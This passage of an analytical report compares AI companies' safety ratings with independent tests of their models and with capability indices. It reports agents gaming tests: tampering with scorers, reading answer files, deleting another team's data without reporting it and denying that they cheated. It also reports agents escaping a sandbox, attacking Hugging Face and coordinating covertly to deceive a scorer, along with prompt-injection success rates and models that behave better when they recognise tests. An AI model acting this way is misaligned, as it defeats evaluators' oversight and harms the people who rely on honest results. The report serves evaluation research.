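eWeek gives no scores or ranking for the four companies. Its account establishes that they differed, but leaves open which of them came closest to the standard, so the assessment neither strengthens nor weakens the case for Anthropic's lead in other ratings.

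Microsoft's results show how much a rating depends on the rater's standard. The company scored 73% on its White House commitments and 3% on AI Lab Watch. Its bug bounties and training programmes helped it meet its commitments, but Stein-Perlman gave it 1% for risk assessment and 0% for preventing misuse. AI Lab Watch offered one person's judgement of how well companies were preparing for extreme risks, while the White House study offers evidence that they kept particular promises, many of them unrelated to catastrophe. Berkeley's assessment compares companies' practices with general risk management, which a company could do well and still be unprepared for the extreme risks that concerned Stein-Perlman.

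## Independent tests of how companies' models behave

The ratings described so far judge companies mainly by what they write and disclose. Other organisations test the companies' models directly, for example by asking a model for help with a weapon or giving it a task it could cheat on.

A company's safety practices may not match how its models behave. A company can follow its safety framework exactly and still sell an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that fakes its results. A company with no framework, such as Alibaba, may still train a well-behaved model because customers want one, so a good test result is only weak evidence of caution.

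### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results, on 1 December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. One benchmark, which includes 20 models, measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks without achieving the task's purpose.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each agent works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of every variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. This definition covers recklessness as well as deceit. In one scenario, for example, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100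 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which an agent cheated in each of 25 scenarios, then averages those shares. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 1/25, or 4%. A score near 4% could therefore come from frequent cheating in one scenario or occasional cheating in all of them.

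| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and possibly others | 16.6% to 44.1% |
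| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The order among the leaders is less certain, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon both fall just outside that range, and their rates are uncertain too. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between any of these models and Grok 4.7.

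Two models from one company can differ more than models from different companies. Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate was 54.8 percentage points higher than Gemini 4 Neon's, a larger gap than the 50.1 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, differ by 10 points, more than the 7.2 points separating the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A rating gives each company a single grade, so it cannot capture these differences, and a customer choosing between Google's models would learn far more from the test.

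Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did badly. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) places those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. But the best of the four open-weight models cheated less often than Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and two closed models did worse than all four. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, argued that a business hosting an open model for its own staff needs reasonable behaviour to be built in, because the business cannot count on the original developer to monitor the model or block bad requests.

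### How much the rate depends on the test

GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% comes from Gray Swan's scenarios, and other tasks can provoke much more cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks that required breaking into a system and finding a hidden piece of text. Some models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the files that ran the test.

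With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so cheating accounted for 37.1% of all passes. Only one model never cheated. Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately. A third set of instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to.

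The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. All five models it tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on a model's own account of what it did. They usually detect cheating by reading records of the test runs or having another AI model judge them, but Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both methods can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one.

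Even a low rate can matter when a company runs many agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the scorer. If 1,200 agents each did one task and cheated independently at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, about 10 would cheat. The July agents also coordinated, which tests of single agents would not detect.

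Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry it tests. It pays for the public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety and security committee. Nothing in the results suggests favouritism, and Nvidia's models did poorly. But Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios favour some companies' models.

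### Rankings on other hazards

The order changes when Gray Swan tests for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The test measures how often at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Claude models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

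Repeated attempts make a large difference to such figures. If each attack had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, then

1 − (1 − *p*)^15 = 0.943,

which gives a *p* of about 17%. For Gemini 4 Argon, the same calculation gives about 0.16%. Real attacks are not independent, but the example shows why a safeguard that usually holds can fail against a persistent attacker.

OpenAI did better than Google on safeguards against misuse. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. A company that cares most about hidden instructions might choose Google, while someone worried about weapons or cheating would choose OpenAI.

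The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, combines several hazards into one number. Its dashboard has a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, and separate rankings for capability. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, describes the six tests behind the Risk Index:

- whether a model refuses to answer biology questions that could aid an attack
- how well it resists attempts to get around its safeguards
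- how overconfident it is on difficult academic questions
- whether pressure makes it state things that it knows to be false
- how much it deceives and exploits others in text-based stories
- how often it chooses harmful actions in text-based games

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score, 33.6, and came second on capability. Gemini 3 Pro was the most capable model in text and vision but had only the ninth-lowest risk score. The risk score is an average that gives overconfidence about exam questions as much weight as help with biology, so someone mainly worried about catastrophe could reasonably rank the models differently.

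Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tracks models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises its first report, from the third quarter of 2025, which found consistently low risk for the GPT and Claude families and rising risk for Grok. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that the risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of its platform in July, so part of that increase may come from a change in measurement.

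### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A model can score better on some safety benchmarks simply because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how common this was. They combined dozens of models' results on standard capability benchmarks into a single score for each model, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

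Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. TruthfulQA, for example, asks questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. A model that knows more facts will usually do better, even if its developer has done nothing to make it more honest. Ren and colleagues called it safetywashing when a developer presents general capability gains as progress on safety. Scores on other benchmarks, including tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), did not rise with capability. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more.

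Researchers have since designed tests that better separate safety from capability. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and colleagues established what a model believed, then checked whether it would contradict that belief under pressure. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. The Center for AI Safety uses this test in its Risk Index. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on capability but ninth on risk, so the index does not simply reproduce the capability ranking. Concordia AI likewise found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were more capable than other models but about as safe.

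More capable agents may cheat less because they can solve more tasks honestly, or more because they are better at finding loopholes. Gray Swan measured lower cheating rates for Claude Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Better training against cheating or greater ability to do the tasks could explain these differences. Repeating the test on tasks that all the models can solve honestly would help separate the two explanations.

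### How the tests compare with the ratings

Gray Swan's results broadly match the companies' order in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index. Five companies have both an Index grade and a reported cheating rate or range. Their order in the Index is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Z.ai and xAI. Gray Swan's order, based on the lowest rate reported for each company, is the same except that OpenAI comes before Anthropic.

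Rank correlation measures this agreement on a scale from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. To calculate it, one squares the difference between each company's two places and adds up the squares. Here two companies differ by one place each, so the sum is 2. For five companies, the correlation is

1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9.

Of the 120 possible orders of five companies, only five agree this well or better. The agreement depends heavily on which model represents each company. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google instead of Gemini 4 Neon, Google drops to last place and the correlation falls to 0.6. A random order would do at least that well about one time in six.

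SaferAI's scores match the cheating results less closely. Stelling and colleagues also put Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead, but they gave Google DeepMind 20%, only four points more than xAI, even though Gemini 4 Neon cheated about a sixth as often as Grok 4.7. The older tests are consistent with Anthropic's high ratings. Claude had the best Risk Index score in late 2025, just before Anthropic came first in the December edition of the AI Safety Index.

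The dates do not match exactly. The reviewers for the July 2026 Index saw evidence on models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, whereas Gray Swan's best results come from models released in November. If the grades reflect lasting habits at a company, they should also be informative about its later models, and the similar order modestly supports this. With only five companies, though, general differences in money and staff could produce the same pattern.

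### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Report Warns of Emerging Frontier Risks as Capabilities Accelerate*, a summary of the report's 2026 edition, warns that models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which could hide dangerous behaviour. In December 2026, OpenAI reported that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *AI safety*. Anthropic's own audit found signs of test recognition even in Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the best Risk Index score.

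If some models recognise tests and behave better in them, a ranking can put models in the wrong order. Suppose model A cheats in 8% of tasks in real use, but recognises half of all tests and never cheats in those. Its measured rate will be 4%. If model B cheats in 5% of tasks and never recognises a test, its measured rate will be 5%, so model A will look better although it cheats more in real use. If more capable models are also better at recognising tests, this error will make the companies with the most capable models look safer than they are.

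However, models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. Nearly all of the models that Kouremetis studied cheated on a hacking exercise with a hidden piece of text to find, which is plainly a test. A model might cheat more in such an exercise because no real person stands to lose anything. Evaluators can check whether recognising a test makes behaviour better or worse by giving a model the same task in an obviously artificial setting and in one that closely resembles real work. If the model cheats more often in one setting than in the other, it is responding to the setting. But if it recognises both as tests, the rates could match and still be misleading.

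## Where the ratings agree and disagree

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all appear in the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings, the Transparency Index and AI Lab Watch. The raters use different scales, so it makes more sense to compare the order in which they place the companies than the marks themselves. Rank correlation does this, as in the comparison with Gray Swan's cheating tests. Its general formula is

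1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of companies and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between their places. Suppose one rater puts four companies in the order A, B, C, D and another puts them in the order B, A, D, C. Every company differs by one place, so *S* is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. The measure ignores the size of the gaps, so two companies that swap places over a single point lower it as much as two that swap over twenty.

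### The order of the five companies

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI | Transparency Index | AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index, both 2025 editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ranking matches SaferAI's except that Google DeepMind and Meta are swapped, and it matches the Transparency Index's except that OpenAI and Google are swapped. In both cases, the sum of squared rank differences (*S*) is 2 and the rank correlation is 0.9.

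A correlation that high would occur by chance only about once in 24 tries, because only five of the 120 possible orders produce one: the identical order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours. SaferAI and the Transparency Index agree less well, with a correlation of 0.7. Fourteen of the 120 orders would give a correlation at least that high.

The raters agree mostly on which companies come first and last. When two raters both put Anthropic first and xAI last, the three companies in between can be ordered in six ways, and three of those give a correlation of at least 0.9 between the two rankings. The raters therefore agree on the order of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta about as well as chance would predict.

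The 0.9 correlation also depends on Meta's overtaking xAI in the July 2026 Index, which uses evidence up to June 2026. The other two raters had collected their evidence before that change. Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks from 2025, and Wan and colleagues scored models chosen in May 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, which is closer in time to both, xAI was still ahead of Meta, by 1.17 to 1.10, and the correlation is only 0.7 for SaferAI and 0.8 for the Transparency Index. The July 2025 edition has the same order and gives the same two figures. SaferAI also updated its ratings in July 2026, so the comparison holds only for the scores in its paper.

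Eight companies appear in both the July 2026 AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index, and the correlation between their ratings is 0.79. This is lower than 0.9, but less likely to arise by chance because it covers eight companies. DeepSeek accounts for half of the disagreement. It ranks fourth of the eight on transparency but seventh in the AI Safety Index, because it discloses a fair amount about how it builds its models and very little about their risks.

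OpenAI and Google swap ranks for a similar reason. Google leads OpenAI on transparency overall, but OpenAI has twice as many points on the indicators for risks, safeguards and monitoring. On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind is ahead mainly because of its safety research and planning, while OpenAI scores higher for risk assessment and sharing information about risks.

### Scope, measurement and weight

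Financial researchers have studied the same problem in ratings of corporate sustainability, which score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six ESG ratings of 924 firms and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71, whereas credit ratings correlate at 0.99. After sorting the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, they attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, where raters judge the same thing in different ways, such as judging labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of court cases. Another 38% came from scope, where one rater covers something that another leaves out, such as lobbying. The remaining 6% came from weight, meaning how much each item counts.

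Berg and colleagues correlated ESG raters' scores rather than their rankings. By the same method, the July 2026 Index correlates at 0.87 with SaferAI and 0.93 with the Transparency Index, well above the ESG figures. These higher correlations do not show that AI safety is easier to rate than ESG performance, because raters can more easily agree on five companies as far apart as Anthropic and xAI than on 924 firms, many of them close together.

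### Meta and Google DeepMind

The AI raters disagree most clearly about the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scores them almost equally, with Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with AI Lab Watch, which they cite as giving Google DeepMind four times Meta's score, 20% to 5%. (The AI Lab Watch site showed 21% for Google DeepMind on 13 July 2025.)

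Most of that distance comes from scope. SaferAI reads only the frameworks, while Zach Stein-Perlman drew on all public information for AI Lab Watch. From the category scores on AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind's lead works out at 16.4 points, of which risk assessment and safety research supply

0.27 × (29 − 1) + 0.14 × (56 − 28) = 11.5 points.

These two categories mostly reward work a company has already done, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, publishing research and helping outside researchers. SaferAI gives Google DeepMind credit only for what is written in the framework, no matter how much of this work the company does.

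The AI Safety Index can be used to check this explanation, because one of its six domains covers only frameworks, as SaferAI's ratings do. Google DeepMind and Meta score much closer together in that domain than they do overall. In July 2025 both received a D+ for their frameworks, although Google DeepMind led overall by 1.76 to 1.06. In July 2026 Google DeepMind received a C for its framework and Meta a C-, while the overall gap was again about 0.7.

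In December 2025, however, the reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+. Google DeepMind's grade had risen from a D+ in July, and the company had published version 3.0 of its framework in September. Stelling and colleagues read that revision less favourably. Under version 2.0, the company's safety case, its structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" as tests and threat models change, whereas under version 3.0 it "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also dropped a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, stopped naming the councils that review decisions, and allowed itself to take competitors' models into account when judging risk.

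SaferAI lowered several of Google DeepMind's marks for these changes, and the company's overall score stayed at 20%. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 report lists the updated framework as progress because it now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the company's internal use of its models. Other things may have affected the December grade, but the two organisations seem to have measured different things, since SaferAI penalised the framework's looser promises while the institute credited it for covering more dangers.

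Firm wording also explains much of Meta's score at SaferAI. Meta received 75% for describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, while Google DeepMind received 10% because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it. On the criterion for halting development when safeguards fall short, Meta received 50% and Google DeepMind 10%. That criterion is worth 3.25% of the total, so Meta gains 1.3 points from the difference, more than its lead over Google DeepMind. But Meta's promise to halt applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which is a large exception. If a scorer took that exception more seriously and gave Meta 25%, Meta would lose 0.8 points, enough to put the two companies level.

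Differences in weighting matter least in explaining why the ratings rank Google DeepMind and Meta differently. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so no choice of weights could put Meta ahead there. In SaferAI's ratings, Meta leads in three of the four dimensions, and Google DeepMind leads in risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. Meta's overall lead is so small that Google DeepMind would narrowly overtake it if risk treatment counted for a third of the score instead of a quarter.

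Scope therefore explains more of this disagreement than measurement does, the opposite of what Berg and colleagues found for ESG ratings. SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's results are compatible, because in 2025 Meta had made somewhat firmer promises and Google DeepMind had done much more testing and research. SaferAI's comparison is more useful for learning what a company has committed to do, and AI Lab Watch's for learning what it has done so far.

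### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

The four raters' similar rankings are weaker evidence than they would be if the raters had worked independently, because these raters share material. SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute its framework indicators and the evidence it had gathered on them. The institute also builds on AI Lab Watch's research tracker, adding newer papers and companies that the tracker leaves out. The institute's reviewers do all the grading themselves, but if SaferAI overlooked a passage in a framework, they may not have seen it.

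This direct borrowing does not produce the agreement. If we remove the two domains concerned, safety frameworks and existential safety, from the July 2026 scores, the five companies stay in the same order, whatever the exact domain scores are within their letter grades. The gaps also stay wide. Google DeepMind scores 2.1 or more, and Meta scores below 1.6.

A larger problem is that all the raters depend on what the companies publish. At least eight of the Transparency Index's indicators have a close counterpart in the AI Safety Index:

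- system prompts
- rules for how models should behave
- rewards for finding flaws
- whistleblower protection
- outside testing before release
- commitments to governments
- ways to detect AI-generated content
- incident reporting

A company that publishes its system prompt gains credit in both the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index. One that publishes a detailed framework gains credit from SaferAI and in the AI Safety Index, and may also earn the Transparency Index's point for risk thresholds. If the company exaggerates in that document, every rater who takes it at face value will make the same mistake. xAI publishes little, so it loses marks in each rating whether or not it does careful work in private.

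Ratings could agree closely with each other yet track companies' actual care much less closely. Suppose that 30% of the variation in companies' scores comes from how careful they are, 50% from how much they disclose and 20% from each rater's own judgement, and that these three are unrelated. Two such ratings would correlate with each other at 0.8, but each would correlate with actual care at only √0.3, or about 0.55. Averaging more ratings of this kind would reduce the effect of individual judgement but not the effect of disclosure. Nobody knows the true shares, and careful companies may well disclose more, which would make the ratings more informative than in this example.

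Reputation could have a similar effect. Berg and colleagues found that a rater that gave a firm a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others, and this "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The AI Safety Index seems more prone to this effect than SaferAI's ratings, because its reviewers give one broad grade per domain and know which company they are grading. SaferAI's scorers also know, but they have to justify 65 separate marks for each company. Anthropic's marks range from 0% for seeking out unknown risks to 100% for how often it promises to test its models, which suggests that the scorers did not simply grade it on its reputation.

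Evidence from outside the companies' own documents can reduce this dependence. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers learned from investigative journalism about practices that companies had not disclosed, and Gray Swan's cheating tests measure what the models do. Those tests also place Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI, which is stronger evidence for that broad division than another rating based on the same frameworks and model cards would be.

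## Whether higher-rated companies have more capable models

Companies with higher safety ratings usually have more capable models, though the match is loose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in every edition of the AI Safety Index. Shortly before each edition came out, they also led the companies it covered on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But the three have never ranked in the same order on both indexes, and the match is weaker for some other ratings and some other measures of capability.

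No published study appears to have compared companies' safety ratings with the capability of their models. In the closest work, on safetywashing, Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on capability benchmarks. The correlations and time lags below are our own calculations from the raters' scores and public capability data.

### What the capability measures count

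Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the ECI. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* for each benchmark, so that the model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

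A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI, a test made of abstract puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model at 150 on the ECI should therefore score

1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 72%.

The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI score, and some companies have no model that qualifies.

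Epoch gives each score a 90% interval, usually four or five points wide for recent models. It changed its statistical method in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents better-justified intervals and direct comparisons between models as the main benefits. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and the chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%.

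Within days, Tim H (2026) pointed out a weakness in the new method at the top of the scale, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The formula never reaches 100%, so Epoch treats a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it 22 points above. Scores on other benchmarks moderate the estimate, but the choice matters most for the strongest models because they get the most perfect scores.

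Arena measures what people prefer. It turns their votes between pairs of anonymous answers into scores on a scale like the one for chess players. If two models are *d* points apart, the higher one should win

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of their contests. A lead of 22 points means winning 53% of the time, and a lead of 79 points means winning 61%. Voters may reward tone and layout as well as correctness, and many everyday questions are too easy to separate the best models.

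Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines fewer tests than the ECI. Its *AI Trends* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the index, including tests of coding, factual knowledge and very hard exam questions. If all nine counted equally, a nine-point error on one would move the total by one point. The company also replaces old tests with harder ones, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

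### One correlation in full

The table compares six companies' Arena scores from March 2026 with their scores in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. Each company's place is its rank among these six.

| Company | Arena score | Place on Arena | Index score | Place in the Index | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1503 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 1495 | 2 | 0.65 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
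| Google | 1494 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1481 | 4 | 2.28 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 1449 | 5 | 0.87 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1424 | 6 | 0.47 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so the rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 14) / (6 × 35) = 1 − 84/210 = 0.6.

Six companies can be ordered in 720 ways, and 87 of those orders would agree with the Index at least this well. A random order would therefore do as well about one time in eight, so a rank correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence of a link.

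xAI causes most of the disagreement. Without it, the only difference is that Google and OpenAI swap places, and the correlation rises to 0.9, which chance would match only about one time in 24. But leaving out the company that fits worst will always raise a correlation, and xAI is an important exception, because a company with an F came second on a well-known measure of capability.

However, the gaps on Arena are small. xAI's 14-point lead over OpenAI means voters would prefer xAI's answer to OpenAI's about 52% of the time. xAI leads Google by only one point, and if the two swapped places, the correlation would be 0.71.

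Ranked on the ECI by their best models released by the end of March 2026, the companies were, in order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. This ranking has a correlation of 0.89 with the Index, and a random order would give a correlation at least that high about one time in 60. The 0.6 correlation used the same six companies and the same month, so the difference comes entirely from the measure of capability.

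### All nine companies on the ECI

The next table gives each company's best ECI score among models released by 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's cut-off for evidence. The scores come from data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September.

| Company | Best model | ECI | 90% interval | Place on the ECI | Place in the Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 1 | 2 |
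| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 151.9–155.6 | 4 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 152.6 | 150.7–156.6 | 5 | 4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 152.1 | 149.3–154.1 | 6 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 149.3–152.0 | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.2 | 147.5–151.2 | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 139.7–145.3 | 9 | 9 |

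The squared differences add up to 12, and the correlation is

1 − (6 × 12) / (9 × 80) = 1 − 72/720 = 0.9.

Only 368 of the 362,880 possible orders of nine companies, about one in 1,000, would agree this well. Including Mistral raises the correlation because it comes last on both lists, but the correlation is still 0.86 without it.

The intervals for Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Meta and xAI all overlap, so their true order could be different. Google DeepMind, for example, leads Alibaba by only one point for third place. The correlation would be 0.70 if those four companies came in the order that fits the Index worst, and 0.93 if they came in the order that fits it best.

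The institute chose the nine companies partly for their capability, so including weaker developers could raise or lower the correlation, depending on how many of those developers publish good safety policies.

### Earlier editions and other ratings

For the earlier editions of the Index, the table uses models released by the end of the month before publication. For the Transparency Index, it uses the models that Wan and colleagues scored. The last column gives the share of random orders that would agree at least as well.

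| Rating | Companies with ECI data | Models released by | Rank correlation | Random orders that do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, December 2024 | 4 of 6 | 30 November 2024 | 0.40 | 38% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2025 | 6 of 7 | 30 June 2025 | 0.66 | 9% |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 8 of 8 | 30 November 2025 | 0.71 | 3% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 9 of 9 | 3 June 2026 | 0.90 | 0.1% |
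| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 7 of 7 | 13 July 2025 | 0.43 | 18% |
| SaferAI, five largest frontier developers | 5 of 12 | 30 November 2025 | 0.10 | 48% |
| SaferAI, all with data | 8 of 12 | 30 November 2025 | 0.67 | 4% |
| Transparency Index | 8 of 13 | The models it scored | 0.74 | 2% |

The correlation for the AI Safety Index rises with each edition, but that does not show that safety and capability are becoming more closely related. The first edition has usable data for only four companies, which is too few to conclude much. Later editions added companies, such as Mistral, that score poorly on both safety and capability. Meta also rose on both measures. In November 2025 it ranked sixth of eight on safety, but its best model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.0 on the ECI, far below the best model of every other company in the Index. By June 2026 it had released Muse Spark and ranked fourth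 in the Index and fifth on the ECI.

SaferAI's scores barely correlate with capability among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind had the most capable model of the five in November 2025 but ranked fourth among them in SaferAI's ratings, one percentage point behind Meta. If those two swapped places in the ratings, the correlation would rise from 0.10 to 0.50.

Adding Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA raises the correlation further to 0.67, because all three were well behind on capability and none was near the top on safety. But the three companies' ECI scores come from old or small models and probably understate what they could build. G42, which SaferAI ranked third, has no score on Epoch's list.

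The missing companies matter even more for the Transparency Index. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places, but Epoch's data has no scores for their models. IBM's Granite is a small model, and all three companies' models were probably less capable than those of the other eight. If so, the correlation falls from 0.74 to about −0.3, regardless of how the three rank against each other in capability. The more open of the large developers tended to have stronger models in 2025, but the most open companies in the wider industry were far behind the frontier.

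The correlation can also change within a few days. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, four days before the date of AI Lab Watch's scores, and rose from fifth to second on the ECI among the seven companies scored. Without Grok 4, the correlation would have been 0.61 instead of 0.43.

### The same top three, in a different order

The three highest-rated companies could also be the three most capable even if the full rankings differ. The table compares the top three in each edition of the AI Safety Index with the top three on the ECI among the companies in that edition, using the dates above.

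| Edition | Top three in the Index | Top three on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |

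The same three companies appear in every cell. A random pick of three from the nine companies in the 2026 edition would produce these three one time in 84. The four editions cover mostly the same companies, and companies seldom change quickly, so the editions are not four independent confirmations.

The match also depends on the dates chosen. With Grok 4 included, xAI would have been second on the ECI in July 2025 and Anthropic fourth. At the end of October 2025, xAI still led Google DeepMind by 146.9 to 145.8, and Google returned to the top three only when Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November. On Arena, OpenAI was fourth in March 2026. A safer conclusion is that the three highest-rated companies have stayed at or near the frontier, and that xAI has sometimes joined them with a much lower rating.

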